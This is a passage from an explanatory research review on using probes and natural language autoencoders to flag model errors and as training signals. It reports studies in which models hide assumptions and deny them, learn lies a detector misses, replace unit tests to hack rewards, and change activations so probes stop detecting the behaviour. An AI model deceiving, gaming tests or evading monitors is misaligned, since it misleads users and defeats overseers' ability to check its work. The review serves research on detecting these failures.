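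56 − 12 − 20 = 24 flagged but mishandled

The 22 and 36 per cent are shares of the correct flags, so the system resolves 32 of the 100 false claims. Their sum matches the 58 per cent overall reduction only by coincidence. The 100 claims are those that remain after training and the inserted revisions have already made the answers more accurate. The arithmetic is slightly approximate because it counts each flag as one claim, while a flag can cover more than one of the claims that Gemini counts separately. The paper's own formula makes the same simplification.

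The most useful comparison is with the untrained Gemma under the same warnings, again with the revisions inserted into its answers.

| Of 100 false claims | Untrained Gemma | Trained Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 4 | 12 |
| Retracted | 9 | 20 |
| Flagged but mishandled | 49 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 38 | 44 |

The untrained model had one attempt at each flagged claim, while the trained model had 32. From those 32, the system took the most common choice (correct, retract or maintain) and then the revision with the highest probe score. The extra attempts made little difference. With a single attempt, the trained model corrected 10 claims and retracted 21.

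The untrained model made 31 per cent fewer false claims with warnings than without them. The trained model with a single attempt made about 57 per cent fewer, so training added about 26 points on a like-for-like comparison. The untrained model resolved only about a fifth of the correctly flagged claims, and these repairs accounted for only about 5 of its 31 points. The other 26 or so came from writing more carefully after the inserted revisions, which is another reason to suspect that the act of revising matters more here than the content of the revision.

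This comparison shows the value of training, because both models received warnings from the same probe. It isn't a test of the warnings themselves.

### Re-asking at random

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) included the random comparison in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*. They asked four vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to count the one to nine objects in each picture. The models came from the InternVL2 and Qwen3-VL families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the five datasets contained simple coloured shapes, and the fifth used real photographs.

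The researchers trained probes to detect counting errors from a model's activations. If the probe put the chance of an error at 50 per cent or more, the system repeated the question, showed the model its previous answer and added "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". The prompt therefore presented the error as certain, even when the probe put its chance at only 50 per cent.

Accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points across the 20 combinations of model and dataset. When the system sent the same message about an equal number of randomly chosen answers, accuracy rose by about 2 points. Using the probe to choose the answers therefore added about 3.6 points on average, and it worked better than random choice in all 20 combinations.

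The largest gain, which the paper highlights, was InternVL2-4B's rise of 15.6 points, from 34.6 to 50.2 per cent, on shapes of varied colour and form. In the control, random re-asking raised accuracy to 45.7 per cent, so about 11 of those points didn't depend on the probe. Re-asking about every picture raised it to 50.9 per cent, slightly more than with the probe.

Re-asking about every picture did at least as well as the probe in 8 of the 20 combinations. It did much worse than the probe with the smallest model, InternVL2-1B, on most of the datasets, partly because a model may change a correct answer when told it is "definitely wrong". A probe is therefore most useful for deciding when to re-ask if a second attempt takes a lot of compute, or if the model changes correct answers too easily.

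When the probe correctly flagged an error, the models fixed it between 4 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the model, dataset and type of probe. InternVL2-1B fixed at most 17 per cent of these errors. Some of the corrections may have been lucky guesses, because the possible answers ran only from 1 to 9, and a model told that its first answer was wrong could guess among the other eight and be right one time in eight.

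The models' activations contain information about the true count that their answers don't reflect. Most probes trained to read the count did so fairly well, even in InternVL2-1B, which gave the right count for only about a quarter of the synthetic pictures. The researchers also pushed this model's activations away from the probe's direction for the model's wrong answer and towards the one for the right answer. On one dataset, accuracy rose from about 27 to 46 per cent, while pushes in random directions did not help. This can't serve as a correction method, because choosing the direction requires knowing the right answer, but it shows that the direction influences the model's answer.

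Detecting an error is different from representing the right count. Models make more mistakes on crowded pictures, so an error probe could score well by recognising crowded pictures, without detecting anything about the model's own mistake. El-Shangiti and colleagues think this explains the high scores of the error probes they trained on the part of the model that processes the image. The same shortcut could have helped the probes that triggered the second attempts. A probe that only recognises hard questions can still be a good trigger, but its success wouldn't be evidence that the model has noticed its error.

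### Uncertainty in the output as a trigger

A developer doesn't need a probe to find answers worth checking. How widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens is a simple measure of uncertainty. Entropy summarises the spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. If a model puts 0.7 on one answer and 0.3 on another, H is about 0.61. If it puts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three answers, H is about 1.03. For ten possible answers, H is highest when all ten are equally likely, at about 2.30.

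El-Shangiti and colleagues compared entropy with their probes as triggers for a different message, which asked InternVL2-1B to recount step by step. On the four sets of synthetic pictures, the entropy trigger changed accuracy by −3.4, −1.7, +1.7 and +6.4 points. The probe trigger raised it on all four, by 4.7 to 16.2 points. A probe trained on the model's mistakes can sometimes detect errors that the model makes confidently, which output uncertainty misses. However, the comparison covers only one small model, and the probe had the advantage of training on labelled errors from the same kind of picture.

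Entropy did much better as a trigger in *Reinforcement Inference*, by Sun (2026). Sun gave DeepSeek-v3.2, an open model with about 685 billion parameters, 12,032 exam questions with ten options each. The system asked a question a second time when the entropy over the options was above 0.8 or the top option's probability was below 0.6. The second prompt included the model's first answer and told the model that its output had shown high uncertainty, but not that the answer was wrong. It then asked the model to discard that answer and solve the problem from scratch.

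The trigger selected 61 per cent of the questions for a second attempt, and overall accuracy rose from 60.7 to 84.0 per cent. When Sun asked again about every question, accuracy reached 84.4 per cent, so the whole gain was available without measuring uncertainty. The trigger's contribution was that it avoided 39 per cent of the second attempts, which is still useful. A random choice of 61 per cent of the questions would be expected to capture only 61 per cent of the gain, for an accuracy of about 75 per cent.

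Sun also tested whether the wording of the second prompt alone could explain the gain by giving the model the same instruction on its first attempt. Accuracy fell below the starting level. Sun takes this as evidence that the gain doesn't come from a generic instruction to think carefully. This is a weak control because a prompt about an uncertain earlier attempt may confuse a model that hasn't made one. An instruction to reason step by step, with no mention of an earlier attempt, would have been a better comparison.

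### Errors that a model represents but does not report

A probe would be of little use if a model admitted its mistakes when asked. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether Gemma 3 27B does this, using 7,227 trivia questions. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. In a later prompt, the researchers showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and then asked for a second answer.

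Gemma confirmed 98 per cent of its right answers and 68 per cent of its wrong ones. When it rejected a wrong answer, it nearly always changed it, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its overall accuracy rose 3.7 points, from 75.5 to 79.2 per cent. This test used no probe, so a probe-triggered system would have to beat this kind of gain.

The researchers then trained a probe on the activations at the line break right after the answer, before the model had read the request to check it. Among wrong answers, the probe predicted with an AUC of 0.958 whether the model would go on to call the answer wrong. The best combination of the model's stated confidence and its output probabilities reached 0.715. The activations therefore already contain an evaluation of the answer that the stated confidence only partly expresses.

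This probe predicts the model's own verdict on its answers, and the model judges two-thirds of its wrong answers to be correct. The high AUC therefore doesn't make the probe good at finding errors. A warning based on it would mostly repeat what the model would say if asked. To add information, a probe has to be trained on whether answers are correct, as Goodfire's was.

Goodfire's experiment also compares what the model's activations contain with what it writes. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write 256 revisions for each flagged claim and chose among them using either the grading probes or Gemma's own written ratings from 1 to 10. With a single revision, Gemma resolved about 17 per cent of the correctly flagged claims. Choosing by its own ratings raised this to 22 per cent, and choosing by the probes to 34 per cent. They conclude that Gemma represents which revisions are better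 but can't express this in its ratings. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded revisions, while Gemma had no training in giving ratings. Part of the difference may come from the probes' training on Gemini's grades.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) shows that a probe can detect errors almost perfectly and still be no use for correcting them. The researchers gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced the answer to one step with a wrong value. A probe could tell these conversations from the unaltered ones with an AUC above 0.98 in every model. It also detected kinds of error that were absent from its training data, so it hadn't just memorised particular mistakes. The models' output showed almost no sign of the error. The researchers examined 258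 conversations from each of the four models without extended reasoning and found no hedging. When asked for a confidence score, the models almost always gave extreme values, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores.

Yet the same probe performed at chance when predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong (AUC 0.47 to 0.53). The researchers had trained it to detect an altered step, and every conversation in this second test had one, so it may have had little to tell them apart by. A probe trained on the final outcome might have done better. The models also solved only 13 to 31 per cent of the problems even with no error inserted, so in most cases a warning about the altered step couldn't have led them to the right answer.

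Goel and colleagues also used the probe as a trigger. On 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B, they tried three responses to a flag:

- A fixed instruction to recheck the earlier work changed nothing. It rescued no wrong answers and spoiled no right ones.
- Having the model redo the previous step from scratch rescued 21 answers and spoiled 16.
- Having the model write four versions of the next step, and keeping the one that the probe scored as least error-like, rescued 4 answers and spoiled 1.

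The recheck instruction is the closest of these methods to a warning, and its failure shows that asking a model to recheck its work can have no effect even when the request is well founded. The other two methods changed what the model worked from. Their gains are small, and the researchers report no comparison in which they regenerated steps at random, so the results don't separate the probe's contribution from the benefit of simply generating a step again.

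A correct warning doesn't help much unless the model can also reach the right answer. Predicting which errors a model can fix would let a system ask for a correction in those cases and a retraction in the others. Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a signal in the 856 cases where Gemma had changed a wrong answer. Neither its stated confidence nor its output probabilities predicted whether the new answer would be right. The probe at the line break did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.614. A similar probe reached 0.774 in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model. Kumaran and colleagues suggest using the signal to decide when a model should try to correct itself, but they didn't build such a system.

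## What happens when the readout is wrong?

A model that receives a warning usually can't tell whether the probe behind it was right. Probes give wrong results when they respond to wording or framing instead of the concept they are named after, or when the text or model differs from those used in training. Descriptions written by another model often contain invented details. The harm from a wrong readout depends on how readily the model receiving it abandons a correct answer, and on how rare real errors are.

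### Probes that track something else

A probe detects whatever separates the two sets of examples it was trained on. If every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, a probe that detects the instruction will look as accurate as one that detects lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained to tell deceptive instructions from honest ones did not consistently rank a model's actual lies.

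von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such shortcuts in probes from earlier work. In one test, the model got a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer broke the instruction, "(13)", and the wrong one followed it, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, so they were mostly detecting whether the answer obeyed the instruction. The exception reached 0.96 here but ranked the answers in exactly the wrong order in another test.

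The researchers also had models answer factual questions in character, for example as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes separated these false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, but the prompts alone were enough to distinguish them. When the researchers put true and false answers after the same character's prompt, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

It's debatable whether this counts as an error, since the flat-earther would call the false answer true. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the assistant normally says when it has no incentive to lie, reasoning that the user gets the same false claim either way. They also trained a new probe on extra examples in which the true answer disobeyed an instruction. Its AUC was 0.98 when both answers followed the same prompt. Other shortcuts probably remain undiscovered, because one older probe passed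 all their targeted tests on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.17 on the characters.

Shortcuts also cause false alarms. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on text that was false but honest in context. The probes flagged 87 to 100 per cent of sarcastic remarks, answers in a "wrong answers only" game, and lines an actor was rehearsing. They flagged fewer than 36 per cent of translations and paraphrases of deceptive dialogue, so a deceptive topic alone was usually not enough to trigger them. A model shown these readouts would get a deception warning for most of the sarcasm it wrote at a user's request.

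The problem extends beyond deception. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that concept probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. But wording rarely explains all of a probe's accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request calls for. On requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 94 to 60 per cent, while three classifiers that saw only the text fell to between 36 and 39 per cent.

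### Unfamiliar lies and changed models

Most tests of lie detectors use models told to lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead fine-tuned models to hide something even when the prompt didn't tell them to. One model assumed that the user was a woman. It used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it was hiding this assumption.

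Their detectors did much worse on these models. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left alone, so 0.5 is chance. For the three detectors that used activations or output probabilities, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had chosen models whose hidden beliefs were visible in that reasoning, which favoured the judge. Across 31 open models, all four detectors caught prompted lies better in more capable models, so the drop seems to come from the kind of lie rather than a general failure on stronger models.

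A readout's reported accuracy can also be wrong. One widely cited probe reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set its threshold, and the catch rate fell to 73.2 per cent after they corrected it.

Further training can stop a probe from working on the model it was built for. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps. The information was still in the activations, and a simple conversion from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes. Scores can drift even within a conversation, as Baldelli and colleagues found when their monitors' scores changed on identical sentences.

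### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study and are trained while that model stays unchanged. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads only those paragraphs and produces a vector. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when this vector is close to the original activation, while the reconstructor learns to produce closer matches.

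Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average activation)

If guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a model would be thinking at the end of each one. They first trained both parts on these guesses, which brought the fraction to 0.3–0.4, and then began reinforcement learning. A penalty for moving far from the initial model helped keep the text readable.

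The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In a separate test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme. They converted both versions to vectors and added the difference to the model's activations, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

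### Why good reconstruction allows false statements

The training objective compares the original activation with its reconstruction, but doesn't test whether the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "cats" for every activation about dogs. The reconstructor could learn to turn "cats" into a dog activation, and the false description would receive the full reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

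The blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained normally and the other started from statements that Claude had deliberately made false. The normal one explained 70 per cent of the variance and the other 68 per cent, but a judge rated only 7.6 per cent of the normal one's claims as plausible, and 0.7 per cent of the other's. The false statements usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

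Many details also have little effect on the reward. Dingeto took descriptions from a released autoencoder and replaced one claim at a time with a false one. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 replacements of specific claims made a detectable difference to the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test often missed information that was known to be present.

Dingeto also found private codes in toy models, where the reconstructor relied on false wording that was little use to a separately trained one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own autoencoders for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction barely got worse, so private codes probably don't explain most of the false claims about Claude.

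### How much the descriptions invent

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, with Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28 per cent of claims about a named entity and 24 per cent of claims about a specific detail. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions.

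The rates are worse for the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the autoencoders' claims. When they trained new autoencoders by the same method, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Anthropic had found a roughly flat rate over training in its own models. Differences in the models and the judges may explain the disagreement, but better reconstruction did not bring fewer false claims in either case.

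All these figures come from checking claims against the text the model was reading. Claims about what the model was thinking matter more to a developer looking for hidden motives, but they can't be checked this way, so their error rates could be higher or lower.

Even so, the descriptions carry a lot of information. Using the same released autoencoders, Lek and colleagues found that a judge shown only a description could pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens.

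*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the effects of rewarding true claims and penalising false ones during training. Fifty extra steps of this training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Using the same rewards and penalties throughout training made the descriptions vague and heavily hedged, which avoids false claims by saying less.

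In another test, Qwen3-8B received descriptions of its own activations and was asked for a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The questions were worded in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen did better with the descriptions than with the text itself. So a readout with many invented details can still help the model that receives it, at least on questions about the general character of a text. A stronger model has less to gain, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone.

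### False heartbeats

Psychologists have studied how people respond to false readings of their own bodies. In 1966, Stuart Valins showed male students ten slides of semi-nude women while playing fake heartbeats that the students believed were their own. During five of the slides, the heartbeat sped up for some students and slowed down for others, and the students liked those slides more than the rest. Students who heard the same sounds but didn't think they were heartbeats showed no comparable preference.

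Valins suggested that the students looked for something in the picture to explain their supposed reaction. In 1971, John Barefoot and Ronald Straub found support for this when they showed that the effect depended on participants having enough time to study the pictures. Valins later reported that the preference persisted even after he told participants that the heartbeats were false.

Valins and Alice Ray made a stronger claim in 1967, that false heartbeats suggesting calm made people more willing to approach a snake, but later attempts to replicate this failed. Critics also pointed out that false feedback can change a person's real heart rate, so its effects may not come from belief alone. And the students were judging attractiveness, so they had no correct answer to abandon.

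### When a model gets a false warning

There appears to be no published experiment in which researchers told a model that a false reading came from its own activations and counted how often it then abandoned a correct answer. The random scores that Baldelli and colleagues used as a control come closest, but the models in those sessions had no correct answers to abandon. Any estimate of how often this happens has to come from studies of other kinds of false or unfounded feedback.

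In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked ten models classification questions and then challenged the answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell. Those models are now old, and a milder question has much less effect. When Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B whether its answer was correct, it confirmed 98 per cent of its correct answers.

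Nobody has tested whether a warning said to come from a model's own activations persuades the model more than a user's doubt does. The warning could be more persuasive because the model can't check it, or less persuasive because it puts no social pressure on the model to agree.

### Most warnings can be false

When a model rarely makes false claims, even a fairly good probe can give mostly false warnings. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 claims are false, and a probe flags 80 per cent of the false claims and 5 per cent of the true ones. It gives 16 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so about 25 per cent of its warnings are right.

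Whether these warnings help depends on how the model responds to them. Suppose it fixes or withdraws 58 per cent of the false claims it is warned about, as Goodfire's trained Gemma did, which removes about 9 errors. If it also abandons 2 per cent of the true claims it is warned about, it loses only 1 of them, but if it abandons 46 per cent, it loses about 23 and the warnings do more harm than good. If losing a true claim is as bad as leaving a false one in place, the model breaks even when it abandons about 19 per cent of those true claims.

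Suppose 80 per cent of a probe's warnings are right when 20 per cent of a model's claims are false. If the model starts making far fewer false claims, the share of correct warnings could fall to about one in four. A probe that works well on an error-prone model can therefore become harmful as the model improves, even if the probe gets no worse. The developers could raise the probe's threshold, or tell the model that only about one in four flagged claims is false, which is a reason to check a claim but not to withdraw it.

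## What happens when a readout becomes a training signal?

A false warning shown during a conversation affects at most that conversation, but training with a probe changes the model's weights, so the probe's mistakes can affect everything the model writes afterwards. Researchers have still used probes in training to reduce lying, toxicity and cheating on tests. This worked best when the probe caught most of the bad answers, the training kept the model close to a well-behaved earlier version, and honest work earned a decent reward. Under less favourable conditions, some models kept the unwanted behaviour but the probe stopped detecting it.

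### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a question, each half the time. A falsehood probe scores the first answer 0.9 and the second 0.1, so the average score is 0.5. Training can lower the average by making the first answer rarer. If the model gives it 40 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.42. Training can also change the activations so that the first answer, word for word the same, scores 0.7. The average then falls to 0.4, but users get the false answer as often as before.

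Both possibilities appear in the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that raises the average reward fastest. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the text y, and R(y) the reward for it. The average reward is the sum of p(y)R(y) over all texts. If R depends on the model's own activations, a change in the weights changes both factors, and the product rule gives

gradient = Σ R(y) grad p(y) + Σ p(y) grad R(y)

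Since grad p = p grad log p, this is the same as

gradient = E[R grad log p] + E[grad R]

where E is the average over the texts that the model writes. The first term makes high-reward texts more likely. The second raises the reward of each text as it stands, by changing the activations it produces.

Standard policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, treats each reward as a fixed number and omits the second term. A loss that backpropagates through the probe includes it, because backpropagation computes how each weight affects the score, and training then adjusts the weights to lower that score. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, make the same comparison for a cost instead of a reward. They point out that the readout can still change when the second term is omitted. The activations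 change whenever the weights do, so the same text may score differently later in training.

Scoring the text on a frozen copy of the model, as Prasad and colleagues did, holds the readout fixed, so grad R is zero. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, rewards from a frozen copy led to less harm at the same level of usefulness than rewards from probes that they kept updating, and the trained model was easier to monitor. In their experiments on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task, letting the gradient pass through the score made the original probe much less accurate, even when the hacking stopped. A new linear probe, fitted to the trained model, could detect the hacking again.

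### How large should the penalty be?

Even with a frozen copy, training can still favour text that the probe misjudges. Suppose the developers subtract L times the probe's score from the task reward, and the model can give three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Task reward | Probe score | Total when L = 1 | Total when L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Faulty, high score | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −3.5 |
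| Faulty, low score | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The honest answer beats the first faulty one if L exceeds 0.5, since 0.6 − 0.1L is then greater than 1 − 0.9L. It beats the second if L exceeds 4, since 0.6 − 0.1L is then greater than 1 − 0.2L. But the developers can't make L too large, because a blank answer with a task reward and probe score of 0 would beat the honest one once L exceeded 6.

Several of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If a group contains one answer of each kind and L is 1, the average reward is about 0.47. The low-scoring faulty answer's reward is 0.33 above that average, while the honest answer's is only 0.03 above. Without the low-scoring faulty answer, the average would be 0.3 and only the honest answer would be reinforced. The outcome therefore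 depends partly on which faults the model produces during training.

This sort of payoff comparison can predict how training ends. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards for verdicts on computer programs, without using a probe in training. The verdict "correct" always earned b, even on a buggy program. The verdict "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the program failed, which it did with probability p. On a buggy program, honesty therefore has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b. One of their models started with p = 0.735, so with b = 1, r had to be above 1.36 for honesty to have the higher expected reward.

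They tested the prediction in seven conditions, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics. When pr/b started above 1, no run ended with the model mostly bluffing. But when the ratio was 3, the large reward for honestly calling a program buggy led both programming models to call about half of the correct programs buggy too.

### Toxicity

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried training with and without a gradient through the probe. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no alignment training, and asked it to respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled 23 per cent of its responses toxic. They fitted each probe to the activations for 500 responses that this classifier had labelled.

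In the version without a gradient through the probe, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments, and the researchers used the probe to pick the most and least toxic of the five. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. Because the probe scored the responses before training began, this works much like scoring on a frozen copy. For comparison, they also trained a model on pairs selected with the text classifier.

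| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell in all three cases, and after training on probe-chosen pairs, the old probes still detected it well. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model had to keep the features the probe detects to learn the probe's preferences. This explanation is hard to accept as stated, because the model receives only pairs of texts, whether a probe or a classifier chose them. The researchers ran each condition once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so some of the differences may be noise.

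In the other version, they fine-tuned the model on the toxic comments themselves and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss, with the gradient passing through the probe. Ordinary fine-tuning on this text raised the toxicity rate from 22 to 38 per cent. With the penalty it rose to 35 per cent, or three fewer toxic responses out of 100. The AUC of the probes used in training was 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, and retrained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973. The penalty had little effect, but it had to offset training on entirely toxic text, so the experiment doesn't show that the DPO method is better in general.

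### Lie detectors and human labels

People who rate a model's answers may prefer a lie they don't notice. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a system in which a lie detector flags suspicious answers for more careful and expensive checking. They built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one, a company's finance chief asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened, and the app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to underage users.

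The researchers simulated the raters with a fixed rule that gave 2 points to a lie the detector missed, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie it caught. The detector was a logistic probe on the original model's activations, and they used it only to label the data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the resulting preferences, using either DPO or GRPO with a reward model, a second network trained to predict the raters' preferences.

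If the detector's recall is t, a lie earns an average reward of 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t. This is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth when t exceeds one third, so even a mediocre detector would make honesty more rewarding for a model that couldn't tell one lie from another. With GRPO, however, more than 85 per cent of answers were deceptive when recall was below about 70 per cent. The training had evidently favoured the kinds of lie that earned the higher reward.

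GRPO generally produced honest models when recall was above 90 per cent. In one run with 95 per cent recall, 8 per cent of the answers were lies, compared with 22 per cent for the original Llama model. DPO kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of recall, and one model trained with 82 per cent recall lied 15 per cent of the time. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples the model's own answers and reinforces those that earn a high reward, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. But a rate just below 25 per cent would be no improvement on the original model, so DPO's advantage at low recall is mainly that it avoids making the model much worse.

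To catch more than 99 per cent of the lies, the detector also had to flag over 10 per cent of the truthful answers. In the main experiment, expert raters checked every flag, so a false alarm only took up their time. In a preliminary variant without this check, flagged truthful answers lost reward, and deception increased again when the detector caught more than 90 per cent of the lies.

It's unclear how these thresholds change with scale. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend, and detectors were slightly more accurate on the larger ones. But with a more capable reward model, the detector needed higher recall before the trained model became honest. A larger model might also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

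### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning often includes a charge for moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over texts, p, has moved from the reference model's distribution, q:

D = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y))

Training then maximises the reward minus β times D, where the developers choose β.

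Suppose the reference model gives a certain kind of answer once in 100 times, and the trained model gives it every time. If nothing else about these answers changes, D is ln 100, or about 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. If the reference model gives that kind of answer once in a million times instead, D is about 13.8 and the penalty is 1.38. If either change would raise the reward by 1, only the first would be worth making. With β = 0.05, the penalty for the second would fall to 0.69, and that change would be worth making too.

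The penalty discourages a model from learning to produce strange text that happens to score well. Cundy and Gleave saw this in the GRPO runs where the detector's recall was about 70 per cent. When the penalty's weight, β, was below 0.05, about 90 per cent of the answers were lies that the detector missed, and many were badly written. Deception fell towards zero as β increased. β mattered much less when recall was about 90 per cent, and it made no clear difference to the DPO models.

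The penalty pulls the trained model towards the reference model, so it protects honesty only if the reference model is mostly honest. The penalty also slows useful learning. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a strong penalty would be practical for frontier models, because developers train reasoning models with smaller and smaller values of β.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* instead penalises differences between the two models' next-token predictions on the prompt alone, which leaves the trained model free to change its answers. This is meant to keep the model from changing how it represents the task. Across three tasks, the method kept reward hacking below 3 per cent, whereas standard training reached rates of up to 100 per cent. Accuracy was the same or better. The method needs no probe, so it is a useful comparison for probe penalties.

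### Penalties for reward hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared ways of using a monitor during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model earned a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing the tests, but a loophole let it replace the tests with its own. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Without a monitor, the model learned to exploit the loophole in all ten runs.

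The researchers then trained a probe on examples from other tasks and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe flagged an answer. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the model was slightly worse at programming than before training. A simulated monitor that made random errors did at least as well as the probe with an accuracy of only 70 per cent, even though the probe had been no less accurate in tests before training. A real probe tends to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of text, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random errors don't.

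With a simulated monitor that is 90 per cent accurate and a penalty of 3, hacking earns 3.5 minus an average penalty of 2.7, or 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 per cent of the time earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. Before training, however, the model solved only about 20 per cent of the problems. At that rate, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 − 0.3, which is also 0.8, so the reward would not have favoured honest attempts over hacking.

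This is one reason to expect easier problems to reduce hacking, and they did. When the model could solve 49 per cent of the problems at the start, only 6 of the 10 runs without a monitor led to hacking. Reward can't be the whole explanation, because without a monitor hacking still earned far more reward than honest work. The model also discovered the loophole about 70 training steps later on average.

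Wong and colleagues found that larger and more frequent penalties reduced hacking but were also associated with larger drops in the probe's score for the same text. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and set at its largest size, 40 per cent of runs ended with a model that wrote only incorrect programs. This is similar to the blank answer in the earlier example, which gets the highest reward when L is too large.

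Two changes to the method helped:

- **A more relevant probe.** The researchers trained a probe on answers from three earlier runs in which the model had learned to hack. It suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. This requires developers to know about the loophole and let some models exploit it first.
- **Screening.** Instead of penalising flagged answers, the researchers removed them from the training data. The probe's scores for the same text then stayed stable, although some runs still led to hacking that the probe had missed from the beginning.

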